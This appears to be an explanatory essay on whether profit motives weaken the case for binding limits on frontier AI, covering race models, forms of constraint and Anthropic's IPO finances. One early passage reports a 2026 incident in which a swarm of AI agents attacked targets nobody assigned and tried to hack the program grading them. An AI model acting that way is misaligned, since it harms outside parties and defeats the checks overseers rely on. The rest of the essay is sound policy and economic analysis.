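# Whether commercial incentives undermine the case for constraining AI development

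## The case for constraining AI and how profit bears on it

Proposals to constrain AI development would put binding limits on how companies build or release the most capable AI systems, ranging from compulsory safety tests to a complete pause. Campaigners were asking for a pause as early as 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 the companies began asking for limits too. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September. At the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Legislation in the United States has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought that could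 change once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

The companies that train the most capable models, usually called frontier companies, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI close behind. They sell access to their models to people and businesses, who use them to answer questions, write code and do other work. Google and Meta also have much older advertising businesses. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slower AI development, Gan (2026) points out that serving customers, developing stronger models and researching safety all require the same chips, so using more chips for safety leaves fewer for the other two.

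### The argument and its premises

The case for constraint comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI development carries serious risks to people outside the companies that do it.
2. More time, or more checks, would reduce those risks.
3. The reduction is worth what it costs.
4. So AI development should face binding limits.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, is the broadest survey of the risks. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and wider effects such as lost jobs. The evidence for these risks is uneven. Criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, but in February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control,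 where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

That judgement used evidence from before December 2025 and is now dated. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points to an incident from the summer of 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. A reader can accept that the incident happened without accepting this forecast. But most victims of such an event would be neither customers nor shareholders of the company responsible, which is all the first premise requires.

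More time would not necessarily help. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He argues that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

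Gan shows how much the case for delay depends on the productivity of safety research. In the model, some of the danger comes from each step up to a stronger system with unknown properties, and some from each month that a capable system is in use. Slowing down leaves the danger from the steps unchanged and adds months of use. Delay therefore helps only if people learn how to reduce the danger in the meantime, and nobody has measured how fast safety research does that. In Gan's scenario, the final system without protection is about 57 times more dangerous than the regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. That takes about 17 months if every chip is used for safety research. At half the assumed productivity it would take 34 months, but the scenario allows only 30 months for all development before a rival could overtake.

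Constraining AI also delays its benefits. One policy in the same scenario lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. The 75 percent is an input to the scenario, a judgement that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Somebody who put the figure at 2 percent would find the policy much less worthwhile. The model also leaves out some losses. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on his own account a year's delay would mean more people die of them.

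Even if all three premises hold, they support only slower or more careful development, which a company could in principle choose by itself. The case for a *binding* limit also requires the premise that developers will not do enough without one. Much of the dispute about profit is about this unstated premise.

### What a constraint would look like

"Constraint" covers very different rules that companies would have to obey. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted frontier models to be tested and audited as airplanes are, with releases blocked if they fall short. He later recommended a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project proposed several other rules, which Gan sets out.

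| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Required tests | Outside testers examine every frontier model before the company may release it |
| Licence | A regulator can block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests |
| Waiting period | For 60 to 90 days after finishing a model, the company may not use it to build a successor |
| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models that are at least nine months old |
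| Compute floors | At least 70 percent of computing power serves customers and 25 percent goes to published safety research |
| Risk ceiling | A company must slow down if assessors put its risk of causing an existential catastrophe above 1 percent a month |
| Pause | Work on stronger models stops for a time, and all the chips serve customers |

These rules fail in different ways. Compute floors leave at most 5 percent of a company's chips for building stronger models, and an inspector can check compliance by looking at what the chips are doing. But they limit the pace of development without setting a limit on the danger. A risk ceiling does set that limit, however long the delay, but somebody has to estimate the danger, which is much harder than checking how chips are used.

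Voluntary promises may be useful, but they are not constraints in this sense. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. The waiting period also shows the difference between a voluntary promise and a constraint. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic, acting alone, adopted 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors to keep pace.

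### Four terms from economics

An *externality* is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians who had no say in the purchase as well as the driver who chose the car.

A *market failure* occurs when buyers and sellers each act sensibly for themselves but still leave society worse off than it could have been. Causes include externalities and ignorance. For example, airline passengers cannot inspect the software that flies the plane, so ticket sales alone would do little to reward the airline with the safer software.

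A *race* is a contest in which finishing first brings extra reward, so each competitor gains by speeding up. For example, two drug companies seeking the same patent are in a race.

In a *collective action problem*, everyone in a group would do better if all of them held back, but each expects to gain by not holding back. In a price war, for example, all the shops would earn more if prices stayed high, but none wants to be the only expensive shop on the street. Shoppers benefit from the lower prices, and competition law exists partly to stop shops from agreeing to keep prices high. So a collective action problem between companies can be good for everyone else. It harms the public when it involves a harmful externality, as when factories compete by spending less on pollution control.

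### Four claims about profit

People who bring up profit in this debate may be making any of four claims, and they often slide from one to another:

- Competition will defeat any constraint.
- The people who ask for constraint do so for gain.
- Markets already supply enough safety.
- Markets supply too little safety, so AI development needs constraint.

The claim that competition will prevail over restraint is a credible forecast. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains why the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it could be harder to achieve than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Even if they are right, the risks could still be serious, extra time could still reduce them, and the sacrifice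 could still be fair. Predicting that a slowdown will not happen does not refute any of these premises, just as predicting that most drivers will speed does not show that the speed limit is too low.

The forecast can do more damage to the case for constraint indirectly. If a constraint were strictly impossible, there would be no point in saying that anyone should adopt it, but governments have signed arms treaties despite the difficulty. A more serious problem is that a constraint only some companies obey may cost those companies a great deal and protect the public very little. In Gan's model of competing labs, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all. Expected evasion therefore counts against the premise that the reduction in risk is worth its cost. This is a good objection to a constraint that companies can evade, but it requires an argument about costs and benefits,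 which the forecast alone does not supply.

Advocates also conflate whether a pause is feasible with whether it is desirable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI brings great benefits, and that it can be built safely. These are reasons not to want a pause, but they don't show that a pause could not happen.

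Anthropic is the obvious target of the complaint about motives. It leads the race by many accounts, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and asks for rules that resemble its own practices. In *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), EconoTimes asked whether the industry's change of heart was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a suspicious reader will take as an admission of commercial motives.

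Anthropic's commercial motives are a reason to discount what it says about AI's risks, but they aren't evidence about the risks themselves. They would be a strong reason if Anthropic were the only one warning of those risks. The same complaint applies to companies that favor speed. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, and its chief executive's advice, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), was "Run as fast as you can." Karpf does not conclude that AI should go unconstrained. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry write its own rules. He says bank supervisors work because the government requires them. The complaint about motives is therefore a reason for governments to be careful about whose constraint they adopt.

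The claim that markets already supply enough safety challenges the argument's unstated assumption. If customers punish dangerous products, companies will make their products safe without being told to, and compulsory checks will add little but cost. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in an interview summarised in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. The reasoning is standard economics. Buyers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, and a company that expects to be around for years has a reputation to protect. Dario Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

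These pressures are real, but they protect the people whose money or labour the company wants. A business that buys an AI coding tool cares whether the tool leaks its data, but has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. Dario Amodei evidently does not think the market is enough either, since he calls for legislation in the same essay in which he praises these "market-like forces".

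Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, were early to argue the opposite view for AI companies. They argue that the usual pressures on companies to make safe products, which come from customers, lawsuits and regulators, are all weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge a complex model, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor method if the failure might be irreversible. Lawsuits do little about a harm as diffuse as declining trust in what people read online, or about one too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Regulators need a detailed understanding of systems that even the developers cannot fully explain, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can generally move.

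Competition then weakens whatever incentive for safety is left. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish earns the most. If one cuts back on testing to save time, it becomes more likely to finish ahead of the others, so they cut back too. They all finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems.

Being early to market is also worth a lot in medicine, yet drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make these companies bear more of the cost of their safety failures. Together these limit how far competition can lower safety. If that is right, competition is compatible with safety once something enforces a minimum standard, and the problem with AI is that the current minimum is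 low.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their 2019 argument. Arriving second is sometimes more profitable, because a follower can copy the leader's research, and companies then have less reason to hurry. The analysis also treats companies as if they cared only about profit. Askell and colleagues do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies that way can help make it true.

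Seven years later, Bengio and colleagues list market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is AI that produces fake intimate images of real people. The victims suffer psychological and social harm, but this adds nothing to the cost of developing the product. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and countries competing with each other face a similar choice. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on whether these work in the long run is limited.

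This supports the unstated step, that developers will not do enough unless somebody makes them. It has little bearing on how large the risks are or what reducing them is worth, and it does not show that governments would do better. Askell and colleagues concede that bad regulation can increase danger. Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in ineffective measures and late ones may leave people exposed.

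Competitive pressure is cited both as the reason constraining AI is hopeless and as the reason it is necessary. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, starts from the pessimists' premise that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone together. If a limit binds all the competitors, a company that slows down can keep its position relative to them, so rival executives can ask for such a limit while still competing with each other.

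## Why competing companies develop faster than they would together

Since 2016, researchers have built mathematical models of AI races. Most compare how fast companies go when each chooses its own speed with how fast they would go if they had to choose one speed for everybody. Although the companies in these models care about profit and not about the public, they often prefer a slower pace than the one they end up with, because a catastrophe would ruin them too.

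*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) provided the starting point, a model whose set-up is restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Several developers compete to build a very powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take, knowing that care slows it down. The winner's level of care determines the probability of a disaster, which would destroy all of the AI's value. The result is the mutual corner-cutting described in the previous section. How far it goes depends partly on "enmity", or how much a developer would mind a rival's victory compared with a disaster. Developers that hardly mind losing to each other have little reason to take risks to win.

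### More rivals, less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the same choice as a limited budget that each company divides between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a company more likely to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more companies share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

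A company with no rivals gains little by hurrying, except that it earns its money sooner. If it has rivals, hurrying also improves its chance of beating them. Extra competitors are good for customers in most markets. But in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda says that competition can also "create incentives to cut corners on safety" when being first is very valuable.

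Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for companies. They race even above that size. According to Dziuda, this is because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

A made-up example shows how racing can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it is safe, a catastrophe is worth −150 to every company, and the two outcomes are equally likely whoever gets there first. Winning is worth −25 on average (half of 100 minus half of 150). Losing is worth −75, because the loser faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the 100. Every company would be best off if nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but if somebody is going to build it, each company would rather get there first.

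Rival executives can ask for a common limit while still competing. Bueno de Mesquita says they may do so out of self-interest, because industry-wide rules relieve their companies of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Rules they support for this reason can still make everyone safer.

### What a month of delay costs one company

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the difference between companies racing and acting together. Its model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses one share of its computing power to devote to building stronger models for the whole period. A catastrophe at any company destroys the business of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every company ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins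 the *prize*, the extra commercial value that goes to the leader. Finishing early improves a company's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already. Adding up the monthly rates gives the cumulative hazard. Twelve months at 1 percent each, for example, come to 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 11 percent. (The probability is a little lower because a catastrophe can happen only once.)

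The derivation uses five symbols:

- *N* is the number of companies.
- *r* is the discount rate, the fraction of its value that a company loses for each month it has to wait for its money.
- *κ* (kappa) measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ.
- *π* (pi) is the prize as a share of everything the industry will be worth at the end.
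- *V* is the value of a month: how much the cumulative hazard falls if development takes one month longer, because safety research has had more time.

Suppose that all the companies are level, and one of them considers finishing a month later while the others carry on as before.

1. **The gain in safety.** Each company's own development carries 1/N of the industry's hazard. If only one company slows down, the hazard falls by V/N.
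2. **The cost of waiting.** The company gets its money a month later and loses r.
3. **The cost in lost odds.** Its chance of winning the prize starts at 1/N, and a month's delay lowers it by κ(N−1)/N². Multiplying by the size of the prize, and dividing by what the company expects to be worth, gives a loss of κ(N−1)π/N.
4. **The decision.** The company accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

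If a *common rule*, a limit on speed that binds every competitor at once, delays all of them by a month, the hazard falls by the whole of V. Nobody's odds of winning change, because nobody has fallen behind. The only loss comes from waiting, so the companies are jointly better off whenever V ≥ r.

In Gan's main scenario there are three companies, r is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. If one company waits a month, its chance of the prize drops from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which lowers its expected value by 2.5 percent. Waiting itself lowers it by another 0.25 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. The company receives only a third of V in return, so it will wait only if V is at least three times that loss, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, 0.25 percent is enough, so a racing company requires a delay to add about 33 times as much safety as the companies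 would require if they moved together.

The 8.3 percent has three parts. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points and would be present under any arrangement. Another 0.50 points come from the externality, because each company ignores the two thirds of the benefit that go to its rivals. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. This last part is pure waste for the industry as a whole, because some company will win the prize anyway, and one company can improve its odds only by reducing another's.

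### How large the difference is

The table gives Gan's results for the main scenario.

| Situation | Computing power spent on stronger models | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
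| Three companies, but a lottery decides the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, three racing companies finish development in 18 months, while a common rule would extend this to 69. The common rule is close to a pause, since only 0.06 percent of computing power goes into stronger models. Development still finishes because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. The rule is the best one for the companies, but it doesn't account for what customers would lose by waiting or the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry.

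The 75 percent and the 18 months are scenario inputs. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on developing stronger models, then chose the value of κ that makes this their best choice. The model therefore shows how much a head start would have to matter to explain such racing, not whether companies race this hard. Impatience and the externality can explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent. In the fitted model, a one-year lead over two rivals that are level with each other raises a company's chance of winning the prize from a third to 55 percent. That does not seem excessive for an industry in which customers can switch to a better model, but nobody has measured the effect.

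Gan also repeated the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. Racing companies then accept a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 1.7 percent, about seven times the cut required under a common rule. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the original exercise. Gan mentions surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though a scenario in which AI takes off at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future. Below about 12 percent the fitting procedure breaks down, because impatience and the externality are then enough to push companies past the assumed speed even without competition. Companies still hurry when they see little danger, but stopping them then brings less benefit.

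The relative importance of the prize and the externality is also less certain than the split of the 8.3 percent suggests. If a lottery decided who got the prize, 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule would disappear. But if Gan first makes each company count all the danger from its own research, research drops to 3.1 percent of computing power and the risk to 33 percent, so only 39 percent of the difference is left to attribute to the contest. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference, or 44 percent in the less dangerous scenario. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger must gain three times as much safety to make up for any private loss, including lower odds of winning the prize.

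Danger rises with the number of companies in both this model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more companies, while each new company in Gan's model brings its own computing power. For the results in the table, Gan also assumes that adding companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at any given speed. If each new company adds its own hazard, companies may respond by slowing down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

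Racing companies would use some of any improvement in safety research to go faster, which would offset part of the benefit. If safety research were 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the original speed, but only to 66 percent after the companies sped up.

A larger gap in the model is that it leaves out revenue from customers. In Gan's calculation, computing power that a company does not use for research goes to customers but earns the company nothing. A company that slowed its research could actually sell more of its current service, which would make restraint cheaper than the model implies. But a stronger AI model brings in more money as soon as the company releases it, which is a reason to hurry. Gan accepts that service revenue could change the speed of the race, though it is not obvious whether it would make the race faster or slower.

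### When one company slows down alone

*Unilateral restraint* means that one company slows down while its rivals remain free to choose their own speed. Gan has one of the three companies adopt the near-pause that would be best for all of them together. The other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. It would fall to 6 percent if the same limit bound all three, so one company's restraint achieves 27 percent of the gain from a common rule. The proportion is similar for milder restraint. A company that limits research to 5 percent of its computing power achieves 28 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three, and one that limits it to 10 percent achieves 30 percent.

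An 18-point drop in the probability of catastrophe is worthwhile, and a quarter of the gain is only a little less than one might expect from a third of the industry. But by the model's formulas, the restrained company finishes about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. The rivals get the same reduction in risk and better odds of winning than before. A promise to stay slow would also be hard to believe, since the company could gain at any time by breaking it.

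Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that if one company can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, when all the companies are nearly level, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding up if it is small. The main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between the two. The others clearly slow down only when one company falls far behind, because each of them then expects to win about half the time and has slightly less to gain from a further lead. Whether a cautious company makes its rivals more cautious therefore depends on the market, and the models do not settle it.

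### What happens if everybody publishes

In Gan's model, open source removes the contest between companies. If every company publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable as soon as it learns it, they all work from the same state of knowledge and finish at the same time. A company that does more research makes everyone finish sooner, so it cannot improve its own odds of winning the prize.

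In the racing model, a company that speeds up gets all of the benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the extra danger. This externality disappears if every company publishes its research. Each company's research then moves the whole industry forward by a third as much, and both the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion. The company compares V with r, as the industry would under a common rule, and chooses the same slow pace. A lottery for the prize would achieve less, because each company would still ignore its rivals' share of the danger.

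The result requires companies to publish everything immediately. If they delay publication or keep part of their research private, each gets a head start and some of the competition returns. Gan also leaves out that foreign rivals could read the findings. The only danger in the model is that developers lose control of their AI, so it doesn't account for criminals using the published research. These omissions make the result a poor argument for publishing everything, but it does show that companies race because they can keep what they find.

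### Whether a worse catastrophe would slow the race

One might expect companies to slow down by themselves once the danger is great enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Two players are close to deploying AGI, and the first to do so takes nearly everything. Let A be the value of AGI, q the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of deploying it. If the loser gets no share of the market, the payoffs are:

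- Deploying first: qA − (1−q)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1−q)D

The term for the catastrophe, (1−q)D, is the same in both options, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever qA is greater than I, however large the catastrophe. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if qA is greater than I + (1−q)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

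Suppose q is one half, I is 10 and D is 150. Players will deploy once AGI is worth more than 20, although deploying is a good bet only above 170. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, they still deploy above 20, but AGI must be worth more than 1,520 to justify the risk. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the suicide region without deterring anyone from deploying.

The risk of a catastrophe can even make the race faster. If a player believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's, it also expects going first to reduce that risk. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". It equals the size of the catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' probabilities of being safe. The people most worried about AI may therefore have the strongest reason to build it first, if they trust themselves more than their competitors. If both sides believe that their own AI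 is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a very different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down, pause and resume at any time, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point there is a risk, which can grow as the gap widens, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

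Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety does. The result depends on two cutoffs:

- If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β). If the hazard is lower than this, the extra growth is worth the danger to both of them, and pacing cannot last.
- If the leader alone slows to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1−g)α, because its rival does not slow down with it. If the hazard is higher than this, the leader would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. Perpetual racing then stops being an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither company gains by changing its own behaviour.
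- Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and what each company does depends on what it expects from the other.

In one of their numerical examples of the middle case, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone if the other is determined to race. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is set at 0.9. If two level companies pace together, their future profits are worth 0.40 for each unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 if they race. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets 0.340 if the rival always races.

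The disagreement with Tan is smaller than it looks, because the two papers use "higher risk" in different senses. Tan increases the damage from a catastrophe while holding its probability fixed, whereas Fudenberg and Koh increase the hazard, which makes a disaster more likely. Probability matters in Tan's model too, because the winner collects the prize only if there is no catastrophe. If the chance that AGI is safe fell from one half to one tenth in the example above, players would wait until AGI was worth 100 instead of 20.

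The rest of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes will happen if a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous AI, so restraint makes nobody safer. The decision is made once and can't be reversed, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sets the level of danger, and a pause lets safety research catch up. The rival can also respond by pausing, and a company that falls behind can recover. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan acknowledges that the starting point matters, but replies that they describe players who have not started racing yet.

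Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit frontier companies better than Tan's do, because these companies release one model after another and can change their plans between releases. Tan's assumptions would fit a final step, if there is one, after which rivals could no longer catch the leader. In Gan's model, companies choose one speed and keep to it, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down later. If real companies can do so, Gan's figure of 27 percent may understate what one company's restraint could achieve.

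This is not very reassuring. The companies Fudenberg and Koh describe count only their own lost profits, so they may accept a danger that is far too high for everybody else. Both cutoffs rise with α, so the more profitable it is to have a stronger model, the more danger companies will accept before they slow down. And if safety research is already far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing because the research would take too long to catch up.

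Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Companies use their newest AI systems internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a delay between developing a system and revealing it, during which a company can race without its rival noticing. The company keeps the lead it builds, even if the rival then starts racing too. When the danger is low, pacing fails however short the delay is. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. When it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, although racing always remains a possible outcome in this version of the model.

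### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for small amounts of money. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and in a tie each got 50.

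The danger was that a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the number of times that player had chosen the unsafe move, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions of the game. With a maximum of 90 percent, two players who always played safe could expect about 59 points each over nine rounds, while two who always chose the unsafe move could expect about 7 each. But a player who made a single unsafe move against a rival who always played safe would win outright, with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points.

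Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but players chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time in both versions. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict how they would play either. The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing that players did not behave as the original model predicted, and in that version players chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time.

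Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people followed their rivals. Among players who had just made a safe move, the odds of making an unsafe one next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just done so. The theory of racing would predict this, but they found it only after their planned tests had failed. In the type of regression they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless from the start, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and chance could explain the difference.

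The evidence about falling behind is weaker still and gives the paper's title little support. When both players had just played safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to make an unsafe move, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. When a player had just made an unsafe move and the rival a safe one, the estimated effect of being ahead was reversed.

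A laboratory game can test whether people respond to incentives as a model assumes. This one gives some reason to think that people match a rival's risky moves, and that a large personal risk does not stop them from racing. It cannot show how strongly a company would react, because companies have boards, investors and regulators, and far more than £2 at stake. It also cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because there was no comparison group of players without a rival. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas the race models mostly concern danger that companies impose on each other. People might be even more willing to take risks when somebody else bears part of the harm, but Fernández Domingos and Han did not test that.

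## What investors and customers reward

The race models leave out most of the people a company has to satisfy. Investors who want a return, suppliers who expect payment, and customers who can go elsewhere could all push a company to release models sooner, although customers might also pay extra for safer ones. Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so outsiders can now trace much of this pressure in dollars.

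### From capital to the next model

A frontier AI company has to reserve computing power long before it knows how much it can sell. It raises money from investors, signs multi-year contracts for chips and data centres, and then needs enough revenue to pay for them. That revenue depends on customers preferring its models to a rival's, and developing those models takes still more computing power.

Anthropic described its finances in a Form S-1, which companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Investors then bought about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By the end of the first day of trading, the share price valued the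 company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than this. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. A week later, Anthropic put the total at about $895 billion in an amended filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Under seven contracts worth $630 billion, Anthropic must pay 70 percent of that sum whether or not it uses the capacity (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

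Anthropic's customers have not made comparable commitments. According to Kahn, about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, about 2 percent of its $475 billion in commitments. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company told investors, because otherwise it could not meet those commitments.

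Revenue has grown rapidly so far, as Rijo's figures show (the first quarter comes from subtracting the second from the half-year total):

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

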